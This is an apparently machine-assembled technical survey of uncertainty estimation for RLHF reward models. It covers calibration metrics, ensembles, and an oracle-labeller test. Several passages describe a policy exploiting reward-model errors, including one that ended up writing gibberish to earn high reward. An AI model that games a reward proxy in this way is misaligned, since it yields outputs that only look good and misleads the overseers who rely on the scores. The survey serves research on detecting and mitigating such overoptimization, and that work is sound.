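# Cheap uncertainty estimates for large reward models

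## What a reward model can be unsure about

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judges. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to reproduce their choices. It then scores far more responses than anyone could read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure built on this idea, developers train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that earn higher scores.

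*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 human comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes for each. It would therefore help to know which outputs a reward model scores unreliably because its training data includes too few similar examples. For a model with billions of parameters, it would help even more to find this out without training several copies.

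### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models start as language models. Gleave and Irving copy the weights of a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with a randomly initialized linear layer that outputs one real number, and fine-tune the whole network on human comparisons. The large part of the network, called the backbone, turns a prompt and a response into a vector called the embedding. A small part, called the head, turns the embedding into a reward.

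Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response y⁺ that an annotator preferred and the response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. No example contains a score, so training needs an assumption that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards:

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

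A lead of one point gives a probability of 0.73, and a tie gives 0.5. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the two tie, and 1.31 when the preferred response scores one point lower. Each training step therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

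A trained reward model returns a single score for any text. A score of 1.3 looks the same whether the training set contained thousands of similar responses or none. Many settings of the weights fit the training comparisons about equally well but give different scores to new inputs. Ordinary training keeps one of these settings and no record that others would have fit about as well.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, on summarization or on helpful dialogue,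 they disagreed more than half the time.

Optimizing a policy makes the problem worse because it changes what the reward model has to score. The training comparisons are fixed, and often use responses written by other models, while the policy moves towards whatever scores highly, including responses whose high score is a mistake. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs increasingly differed as training went on, most of all where the penalty was weak. Gleave and Irving describe an extreme case from earlier work, in which the policy ended up writing gibberish that earned a high reward.

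### Two kinds of doubt behind one probability

Aleatoric uncertainty about a comparison comes from disagreement or noise in the labels themselves, rather than from missing data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, mostly to real users' requests. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators split over which response is better, and a thousand more annotators would only measure the split more exactly.

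In the opposite case, a reward model trained on everyday conversation compares two answers to 21343 × 39414, one of them correct. Anyone with a calculator would choose the same answer. If the model has no basis for choosing, its uncertainty comes entirely from a lack of relevant training data, and labels on similar problems could in principle reduce it. This is called epistemic uncertainty.

A standard identity separates the two. Let Y be 1 if an annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the model's weights, which the training data leaves partly open. Then

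Var[Y] = Var_θ(p_θ) + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)]

where p_θ is the preference probability under weights θ. The first term is epistemic. It measures how far the probability moves as θ ranges over the settings that the data still allows. The second term is aleatoric: the noise of the coin toss that remains even when θ is known, averaged over θ.

Now suppose the average probability is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. If every plausible setting of the weights gives 0.5, the epistemic term is zero and all 0.25 is aleatoric, as with the necklace. If half of the settings give 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the epistemic term is 0.24 and the aleatoric term is 0.01. Each half gives a nearly certain prediction, but there is not yet enough data to tell which is right. We cannot tell these two cases apart from a single reward model's output of 0.5, even though more labels would help only in the second, where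 they are badly needed.

The first case comes up fairly often, according to Zhang and colleagues. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators each. These figures exclude pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Most of the disagreements were over things like length, format or an underspecified prompt, though outright errors in a response also contributed. Gleave and Irving suspected that this kind of noise was large enough in their summarization data to mask the epistemic uncertainty.

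In practice, a reward model may not even output 0.5 where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested whether a small gap between two scores identifies a disputed pair. They measured this by AUROC, here the probability that a random disputed pair has a smaller gap than a random undisputed one. The models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Training on every annotator's label separately did not fix this.

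The labels are part of the reason. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a preference held with probability 0.51 and one held with probability 0.99 become the same hard label. This cannot be the full explanation, given the result with all the labels. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimators, treats the true reward as a fixed number and attributes all the label noise to the random choice in the Bradley-Terry model, so any uncertainty left in the reward is epistemic. This assumption is simple, convenient and widely shared, but it is weakened because the fitted probabilities can be a poor description of how people actually split.

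### Heads that predict a variance

An obvious remedy is to have the head output two numbers, a mean and a variance, and to read the variance as doubt. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, did this with 8-billion-parameter models and the HelpSteer2 data, in which responses carry scores for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute the head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and training maximizes the likelihood of the observed score R under that normal distribution. Up to a constant, the loss is

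log s + (R − μ)² / 2s²

If half of the annotators give a response 1 and the other half give it 5, a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 minimize the loss. With ten times as many annotators, split the same way, the best variance is still 4. So the head learns the scatter of the labels, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. On inputs unlike the training data, the loss doesn't determine the variance, and the network extrapolates it just as it does the mean.

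Such heads can detect disagreement to some extent. Zhang and colleagues trained a version on all the annotators' labels and reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which response people prefer. These scores are well short of reliable, but better than those of the plain Bradley-Terry models.

Lou and colleagues use the head's variance to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and the largest gap between the scores of three such models trained with different seeds to measure epistemic uncertainty. But the variance predicted by a single head also rose on multiplications of random numbers, which they used to simulate unfamiliar data. This is only weak evidence that one head can detect both kinds of uncertainty, because the familiar examples came from the training set and the experimenters had picked ones with consistent scores, which favours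 a low variance on them. There is also some doubt about what the head had learned. According to Zhang and colleagues, the public HelpSteer2 data had until then contained only scores aggregated over annotators, with the most disputed samples removed. Such data contain little direct disagreement between people, so the variance of a head trained on them must partly reflect whatever the mean failed to fit.

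What the predicted variance means also depends on the loss function. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a sample from the predicted distribution and penalizing its squared distance from the label. Any variance increases the expected value of that loss, so training shrinks it on every input, and in their runs the standard deviations fell to around 0.01. They suggest that the remaining variance reflects the model's familiarity with the input more than disagreement among people. Two heads with the same architecture can therefore output variances that mean different things, so a user has to check how a head was trained before relying on its variance.

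### Comparisons fix only differences

Estimating epistemic uncertainty usually means comparing several reward models or several heads, but their rewards can differ even when they predict the same preferences. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding any constant C(x) to every reward for prompt x leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine the constant, and two models may learn different ones.

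Suppose two members of an ensemble score a pair of responses (1, 0) and (5, 4). Both put the first response ahead by one point and give it a 0.73 probability of being preferred. They agree completely about the comparison, and the standard deviation of the score difference is zero. But their scores for the first response, 1 and 5, have a standard deviation of 2.83, which would wrongly suggest that the ensemble is unsure about the pair if it were used as the measure of uncertainty.

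The error can go the other way. If two members score a pair of responses (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), each response's score has a standard deviation of only 0.71, but the members disagree on which response is better, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Separate error bars for each response omit the covariance, so they aren't enough to calculate the uncertainty of the comparison.

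The same mistake affects anything built on the scores. *RewardUQ* forms an interval for a preference probability by comparing the highest plausible reward of one response with the lowest plausible reward of the other. For the members that scored (1, 0) and (5, 4), with bounds one standard deviation either side of the mean, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.999, even though both members score the first response exactly one point higher. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that taking the minimum or median across members fails for the same reason.

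Their remedy, which *RewardUQ* also adopts, is to centre the rewards during training. They add a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores of each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Perfect centring would turn both members' scores into (0.5, −0.5), and the spurious spread would vanish. The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the members may not stay centred on unfamiliar ones.

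Another solution is to use quantities in which the constant cancels. Gleave and Irving take the variance of the ensemble members' preference probabilities instead of their scores. Reward models trained on absolute ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5 for each response, don't have this problem because the ratings determine the constant.

### Five families of estimator and two uses

Five families of method try to supply the epistemic part that a single score lacks.

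- Ensembles of full models, or of LoRA adapters (small sets of low-rank weight changes trained on top of a frozen model), take the disagreement between separately trained members as the estimate.
- Epinets and ensembles of small heads keep one backbone and put the variation into a small network on top of it.
- A last-layer Laplace approximation trains one model and then places a Gaussian distribution over the weights of its final layer, wide in the directions that the data left open.
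- Dropout sampling runs one model several times with random units switched off and takes the spread of the outputs.
- Generative judges, language models that compare or grade responses in words, can write out a probability or a score of certainty along with the verdict.

One use of such estimates is to lower the reward of outputs whose scores are uncertain, so that a policy gains less from exploiting them. With an ensemble, the simplest cautious rule is to take the lowest score from any member. Another is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that both rules are special cases of one formula, which gives μ − σ²/(2β) for a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ², where β is the weight on the KL penalty.

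The other purpose, and the one that matters here, is to decide which outputs to send to people for labelling. This requires an estimate that separates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among annotators. A cautious policy can reasonably avoid outputs that are doubtful for any reason, and Lou and colleagues filter on either kind of uncertainty. But spending labelling money on the necklace question only buys a fifth opinion where four already conflict. Since annotators usually judge pairs, the useful quantity is the epistemic uncertainty of the comparison, which an error bar on a single response doesn't provide.

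## How to test an uncertainty estimate

Preference datasets don't record the epistemic uncertainty of each comparison, so the simplest tests check something easier to measure, such as whether predicted probabilities match people's choices. These tests work on any labelled comparisons, so it makes sense to start with them. But an estimator can pass them all and still not help in choosing which comparisons to label.

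### Calibration of the predicted preference

If a reward model is calibrated, annotators prefer a response about 80% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins B₁, …, B_M by predicted probability and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |f(Bₘ) − p(Bₘ)|

Here p(Bₘ) is the average predicted probability in the bin, and f(Bₘ) is the share of cases in which the annotator preferred the first response.

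Computing the ECE on preference data takes an extra step because datasets usually store the preferred response first. If we count each pair only in that order, f is 1 in every bin and the ECE is the average of 1 − p, which penalizes a model for giving a probability of 0.6 even when that is justified. *RewardUQ* therefore counts each pair in both orders, with the label flipped the second time. Suppose a model gives one response a probability of 0.8 in each of 100 pairs, and annotators choose that response in 70 of them. The bin at 0.8 then has a frequency of 0.7, the bin at 0.2 has a frequency of 0.3, and the ECE is 0.1. Gleave and Irving instead bin on the probability of the more likely response and compare it with accuracy.

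A model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting its average accuracy, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out. When each pair is counted in both orders, the first response is preferred exactly half the time, so a reward model that gives every response the same score, and therefore always predicts 0.5, has an ECE of zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score is worth reporting as well. It is the average of (p − Y)², where Y is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and only the true probabilities minimize its expected value. The model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25, while a model that predicts 0.9 and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09.

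### Calibration of the bounds

Neither measure uses the uncertainty estimate yet. Call the estimate u(x, y), and turn each reward into an interval r ± βu, where β sets the width. For a fixed prompt, the interval that *RewardUQ* forms for the probability of preferring y to y′ then has these bounds:

upper bound = σ( [r(y) + βu(y)] − [r(y′) − βu(y′)] )

lower bound = σ( [r(y) − βu(y)] − [r(y′) + βu(y′)] )

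With rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.3 for each and β = 2, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the bounds are 0.45 and 0.90. For an ensemble, it's better to take the mean and standard deviation of the score difference across members and apply the sigmoid to mean ± β standard deviations, because this accounts for the covariance between the two scores. The same tests apply to these bounds.

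The bounds are calibrated if the observed frequencies don't cross them. To measure violations, *RewardUQ* bins the upper bounds and computes

Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · max( f(Bₘ) − p̄(Bₘ), 0 )

where p̄(Bₘ) is the average upper bound in the bin. Swapping the two responses turns an upper bound into a lower bound, so the corresponding sum for lower bounds has the same value once each pair counts in both orders. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) is this common value.

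The maximum makes the error one-sided, so an upper bound that is too low raises it but one that is too high does not. An estimator that gives bounds of 0 and 1 for every comparison therefore has a perfect EBCE of zero.

Bounds with no width can also have a low EBCE. If u is zero everywhere, both bounds equal the prediction. Each bin above the diagonal then has a mirror image equally far below it, and the EBCE counts only one of the two, so it is half the ECE. When choosing hyperparameters, *RewardUQ* required an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01. A model with an ECE of 0.015 and no uncertainty estimate would meet both limits. The EBCE should therefore be reported with the average width of the bounds, although even together they can't show whether the wide bounds are on the right comparisons.

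### Whether the uncertainty finds errors

A more demanding test asks whether the model's wrong predictions are the ones it marks as uncertain. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two reward intervals don't overlap, which means that the bounds on the preference probability lie on the same side of 0.5. It calls a prediction true if the response that the annotator preferred has the higher reward. This gives four counts: confident true (CT), unconfident true (UT), confident false (CF) and unconfident false (UF). With T = CT + UT and F = CF + UF, the ranking score is

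RS_α = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

At α = 0, the metric is the share of true predictions that are confident minus the share of false predictions that are confident. At α = 1, the numbers of confident true predictions and confident false predictions are both divided by the total number of predictions, so accuracy affects the metric much more. The paper ranks its estimators at α = 0.2.

In a example set of 110 predictions, 100 are right and 10 are wrong. The estimator marks 40 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones as confident, and the rest as unconfident. At α = 0 the score is 40/100 − 2/10 = 0.2. At α = 0.2 it is 40/102 − 2/30, or about 0.33. The table compares this estimator with two others on the same predictions.

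| Estimator | CT | UT | CF | UF | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags most errors | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flags half the errors | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

At α = 0.2, the estimator that never reports any doubt gets by far the best score because accuracy is high. With 100 right predictions, the term αT triples the second denominator, so confident errors count only a third as much. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs and notes that at α = 1, with the uncertainty set to zero, it depends on accuracy alone. The table shows that much of this problem remains at 0.2. Anyone who uses the score to compare uncertainty estimates should also report it at α = 0, where flagging at random scores about zero.

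Both versions test the estimator at a single width β, while the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) covers every threshold. For error detection, the AUROC is the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a random right one, with ties counting half. The first estimator in the table, reduced to its two categories, has an AUROC of 0.60. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the predictions that remain after removing the most uncertain ones. Removing the first estimator's 68 unconfident predictions raises accuracy from 91% to 95%. Both measures depend only on the ranking of the uncertainties, so multiplying every uncertainty by ten changes neither.

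Label noise limits what we can conclude from any of these measures. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts, for a group of comparisons, that annotators will prefer one response with probability 0.6. Annotators will choose the other response in 40% of cases, and the test counts each of these as an error. Closeness of the prediction to 0.5 would detect such errors quite well, though more training could not improve the predictions.

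*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves that an ensemble's spread carries no information about the label beyond the average probability if that average matches the observed frequency in every group of inputs that receive the same set of member predictions. In such an ensemble, comparisons with an average of 0.8 go against the prediction 20% of the time, whether or not the members agree. An ideal epistemic estimate therefore can't detect errors better than the average probability does. If the spread does add information, the average must be miscalibrated for some of these groups. A fair test of the spread therefore includes the AUROC of the average probability alone, with closeness to 0.5 as the uncertainty.

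### Calibrated probabilities, useless spread

Imagine a test set of 200 comparisons: 100 like the necklace question, with annotators evenly split, and 100 multiplications that the reward model can't do. Now take three ensembles whose average prediction is 0.5 on every comparison:

- In the first, every member predicts 0.5 everywhere.
- In the second, half the members predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01 on the necklaces, while all of them predict 0.5 on the multiplications.
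- In the third, the members agree on 0.5 for the necklaces and split between 0.99 and 0.01 on the multiplications.

All three ensembles have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. Their bounds all contain 0.5, so none has a bound error. Spread can't be used to find the errors either, because picking a winner fails half the time in both groups. Yet labelling the most uncertain comparisons would mean choosing at random with the first ensemble, spending the whole budget on necklaces with the second, and spending it all on multiplications with the third.

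Hoarau proposes a stricter criterion, which compares the variance of the members' predictions with their average squared distance from the observed frequency f. But for members with predictions p₁, …, p_K and average p̄,

(1/K) Σₖ (f − pₖ)² = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − p̄)² + (f − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the variance. The two quantities therefore agree whenever p̄ = f, whatever the variance is. For example, several identical copies of one calibrated model satisfy the criterion with a variance of zero. The criterion can detect an average that is wrong for some patterns of member predictions, but it can't show whether the members disagree where data is missing.

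The problem also occurs with real reward models. Gleave and Irving found ensembles that gave well-calibrated probabilities, but whose spread had a correlation of at most 0.36 with the true error. They needed the true probabilities to measure this correlation.

### The oracle-labeller test

Gleave and Irving got them by replacing the annotators with a model. The test has five steps.

1. Train a reward model, the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons.
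2. Take a subset of the comparisons, discard the human labels, and draw new ones at random from the oracle's probabilities. If the oracle gives a response 0.7, that response wins with probability 0.7.
3. Train the reward model and its uncertainty estimator on the new labels.
4. On test comparisons, compute the true error, which is the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities and the oracle's.
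5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the uncertainty estimates and the true errors. This is the correlation between the two rankings: 1 if they are identical, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

This is the only test so far that isolates epistemic uncertainty, because its measure of error contains no label noise. If the oracle's probability is 0.5 and the model also predicts 0.5, the error is zero, even though the model can't predict the next label better than chance. If the oracle gives 0.99 and the model 0.5, the error is large. An estimator that counts label noise as epistemic uncertainty therefore scores badly. In the example with 200 comparisons, the true error is zero on the necklaces and large on the multiplications, so the third ensemble ranks them correctly and the second ranks them in reverse.

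The true error also includes mistakes that all the members share. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that estimates based on spread necessarily miss these mistakes. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. Regularization, which favours simpler functions, made the members miss the same oscillations, so their disagreement stayed low where their error was high. The members also overestimated the noise there, which would make missing knowledge look like aleatoric uncertainty. A low correlation in the oracle test may therefore mean that the members disagree in the wrong places or that they make the same mistakes.

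The correlation ignores scale, so an estimate that is always ten times too small has the same correlation as a correctly scaled one. If the true probability p* is known, one can check the scale by grouping the comparisons by predicted variance and comparing that variance with the average of (p* − p̄)² in each group. The two should roughly match if p* is like another draw from the distribution that the ensemble represents.

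Unlike people, the oracle follows one reward function and the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The oracle's calibration also sets the amount of label noise. If the oracle and the tested model start from the same pretrained network, they may share blind spots that people don't have, in which case the test will understate the error. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reduced this risk by building their simulated annotator on Gemini Pro and the learner on the far smaller Gemini Nano. Whatever the oracle, the tested estimator has learned from artificial labels, so the result applies to the method and not directly to the reward model that a developer will deploy.

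### Repeated labels and joint predictions

Human labels can partly replace the oracle if each comparison has at least two. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates why with X-rays for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't. With one label per scan, both cases produce the same even split. A second, independent label distinguishes them, because doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

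The same calculation works for preferences. Take a group of comparisons with about the same average prediction. If p* is the true probability that an annotator prefers the first response in one of them, two independent annotators disagree with probability 2p*(1 − p*). Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the aleatoric term. Suppose annotators choose the first response half the time and two annotators disagree on 20% of the comparisons. The total variance is 0.25 and the aleatoric term is 0.10, which leaves 0.15 as the variance of the true probabilities within the group. A good ensemble's variance should be close to that. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, so it allows this check. The check gives averages over groups, whereas the oracle gives an error for each comparison. It also assumes that annotators judge independently, so a shared bias would look like certainty.

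Predictions of several labels can also be scored together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two forecasters of a coin. One is sure that the chance of heads is 2/3. The other thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give each toss a 2/3 chance of heads, but the first gives two tails in a row a probability of 1/9, and the second gives it 1/3. For an ensemble, the joint probability of two labels is the average over members of the product of their probabilities, and the score is the logarithm of that average. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that this can measure how quickly a model would improve its predictions after seeing new data, which is close to what a buyer of labels wants to know.

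Joint predictions are hard to test because labels on unrelated inputs tell us little about each other. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that the number of labels needed in each joint prediction grows rapidly with the dimension of the input, and proposes *dyadic sampling*, which builds the test around random pairs of inputs. In an image-classification experiment in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), adding an epinet hardly changed the loss on single labels but greatly improved the loss on joint predictions.

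### A test protocol

A developer needs three test sets, each with new labels on comparisons that were not used in training or in choosing β. The first comes from the training distribution, shows whether the estimator works at all, and provides a baseline for the other two.

The second test uses data from a new domain. Gleave and Irving trained on summaries of Reddit posts and kept 2,284 comparisons of news summaries for testing. If errors rise on the new domain, the uncertainty should rise too, and it should still rank the comparisons within that domain by how likely the model is to get them wrong. An estimator that only recognizes news articles could show the rise without ranking the comparisons correctly.

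The third set should come from a policy optimized against the reward model under test, because the policy will find mistakes particular to that model. For a first look, full reinforcement learning isn't necessary; Dwaracherla and colleagues approximate it by sampling 100 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. People then choose between each selected response and an ordinary one. The reward model will nearly always predict that the selected response wins, so calibration on these pairs shows how much the model overrates the responses it scores highest. The most damaging cases are those in which people reject the selected response and the uncertainty is low. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to study the estimates in isolation, so its results can't replace this test.

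The first metrics to compute on each set are the ECE and Brier score, followed by the EBCE with the average width, and then the AUROC for errors beside that of the average probability. Each comparison should have at least two independent labels if the budget allows. The oracle test is separate and uses its own versions of all three sets, for which labels cost almost nothing.

The precision of the error-detection measures depends more on the number of wrong predictions than on the size of the test set. If 2 of 10 errors are confident, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 56%, so the 110 predictions in the table aren't enough to distinguish a good estimator from a poor one. β and every other setting should also stay the same across the three sets, because retuning them on the new domain would require labels that a deployed reward model won't have for unfamiliar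 outputs.

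## Ensembles of full models and of LoRA adapters

*RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the most common approach to estimating uncertainty in reward models. They are easy to build, but their disagreement is only informative if the members' predictions differ where training data is missing, and fine-tuned copies of the same language model have a lot in common.

### Building a full ensemble

In a full ensemble, each of the K members is a complete reward model. The procedure is:

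1. Make K copies of one pretrained language model.
2. Give each copy a new head with its own random weights.
3. Fine-tune all the weights of each copy on the comparisons. Each member has its own loss and its own random order of the data.
4. Optionally, give each member a different sample of the comparisons.
5. Score both responses of a new comparison with every member, and take the mean and standard deviation of the score difference.

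If member k puts response y ahead of y′ by dₖ = rₖ(x, y) − rₖ(x, y′), then

d̄ = (1/K) Σₖ dₖ

s² = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (dₖ − d̄)²

Suppose four members give differences of 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.2. The mean is 0.8, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.69, and the standard deviation s is 0.70. Dividing by K instead of K − 1, as some papers do, makes the variance of a five-member ensemble 20% too small on average.

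The loss in step 3 should include the centring penalty, to which Eisenstein and colleagues gave a weight of 0.01. Step 4 is called bootstrapping. For each member, Gleave and Irving randomly chose, with equal probability, whether each comparison counted twice in training or not at all, and kept that choice for every epoch. Each member therefore learned from about half of the data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, gave every member all the data, arguing that a model trained on less is less accurate. Their members differ only in the random head and the order of the examples.

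The standard deviation of the score difference can exaggerate disagreement when all the members score the same response much higher. If one member scores a response 5 points above the other and a second member scores it 9 points above, the standard deviation is 2.83, but the two preference probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9999. The variance of the members' probabilities is therefore often the better measure for choosing comparisons to label.

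### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving built their ensemble members from language models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The training set had 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The task was hard for models of these sizes. Single reward models trained on the full set agreed with the human labels on 61%, 62% and 65% of test comparisons, respectively.

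They first tested whether the ensemble could save labels. A 417-million-parameter ensemble started without any labels and could ask for 4,096 of them. For each one, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random and used one of four rules to choose between them:

- pick at random;
- pick the comparison whose average predicted probability is closest to 0.5;
- pick the one on which the members' probabilities have the largest variance;
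- pick a member at random and take the comparison to which it gives the highest reward (Thompson sampling).

Across five training seeds, no rule was significantly more accurate than picking at random. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and in tests on summaries of news articles. The second rule probably failed because it favours comparisons on which people disagree, a problem the variance rule was supposed to avoid.

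Selecting comparisons by variance could have failed for three reasons. The variance might be a bad estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the rule might use a good estimate badly, or the comparisons might all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than random selection. The oracle-labeller test can check the first explanation separately because it doesn't involve selecting data.

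The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and the true error was 0.25 with 3 members. It rose with ensemble size, to 0.36 with 42 members, the highest value in any of the experiments. Larger models did modestly better than smaller ones. Bootstrapping raised the correlation slightly, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Gleave and Irving point out that a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variance in the error, and they conclude that the failure to save labels was largely due to poor uncertainty estimates.

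This is probably right, but a rank correlation of 0.36 is less bad than it sounds, because even a perfect uncertainty estimate would score well below 1. An uncertainty estimate gives the typical size of an error, while the actual error on a particular comparison may happen to be close to zero. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the ensemble estimates the standard deviation for every comparison exactly. If these standard deviations are log-normally distributed, with two thirds of them within a factor of 1.65 of the median, their rank correlation with the size of the errors is only about 0.45. If two thirds are within a factor of 2.7, it is nearly 0.7. We can't tell from the experiment which case is closer to the truth, so we don't know how much of the gap between 0.36 and 1 a better estimator could have closed.

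The experiment also covered only one fairly narrow task. Gleave and Irving note that picking at random may be unusually hard to beat on summaries, and that the rules were applied only to existing pairs, while newly written pairs might have been more informative. In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, a similar variance rule helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

### One pretrained model behind every member

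Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Most earlier successful ensembles consisted of networks trained from scratch.

This could happen because the members share a pretrained backbone and, before fine-tuning, differ only in the head. Member k's reward is then wₖ · z(x, y), where wₖ is its random head and z is the shared embedding. If the pretrained model gives nearly the same embedding to a right and a wrong answer to a multiplication problem, every member gives the two answers nearly the same score. Fine-tuning changes the backbones, but they all start from the same point and train on much the same data, so they are likely to learn the same features. Gleave and Irving conjecture that there is a trade-off, because staying close to the pretrained model makes it possible to learn from few labels but also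 keeps the members alike.

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the best available test of this explanation because their 25 reward models per task include pairs that share a pretraining run and pairs that don't. The pretraining runs differed in their initial weights and sample of text. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. The middle columns show how often two reward models pick the same summary out of 16, which would happen 6% of the time by chance.

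| Parameters | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining | Share of overrating that a model with shared pretraining reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 27% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 47% |

The last column comes from a second comparison in the same paper. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model selects the highest-scoring of 64 summaries, it gives the selected summaries an average score of 2.88. Reward models from other pretraining runs give the same summaries an average of 2.35, so by their standard the first model overrates them by 0.53. Reward models that share its pretraining run give them 2.63, which reveals only 0.25 of the 0.53, or 47%. For the smaller models, this figure is below 30%.

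These results support the explanation. Two fine-tuned copies of one model agree on many high scores where a model from a different pretraining run would give lower ones. The effect is weaker at 3 billion parameters, and the dialogue data shows the same trend. This is mildly encouraging for larger reward models, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate from. Other pretraining runs are also an imperfect standard, since they can make the same mistakes.

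The effect can be written as a sum. Let P stand for the pretraining run, and d for the score difference from a reward model that someone trains with a random pretraining seed and a random fine-tuning seed. Then

Var[d] = E[Var(d | P)] + Var(E[d | P])

The first term is the average variance among models with the same pretraining, and the second is the variance between pretraining runs. An ensemble built from one pretrained model can only measure the variance within that run. If both terms equal 1, the total variance is 2, but the estimate from a hundred members that share a pretraining run will typically be close to 1. The estimate from five members with different pretraining runs will be 2 on average, though it will be very noisy.

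More disagreement is only useful if it appears where the models are wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure this, but they have indirect evidence, because averaging helps more when the members' errors are less alike. They used 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary summary. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an average over five models that shared pretraining, and 90.0% with an average over five with different pretraining. So different pretraining does make the errors less alike. Repeating the oracle-labeller test with such an ensemble would show whether its members also disagree more on the comparisons it gets wrong.

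Few developers could pretrain a model with many billions of parameters five times to get an uncertainty estimate. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained models, but the largest has 3 billion parameters. Starting each ensemble member from a different public language model would provide variety with less compute, but the members would also differ in quality.

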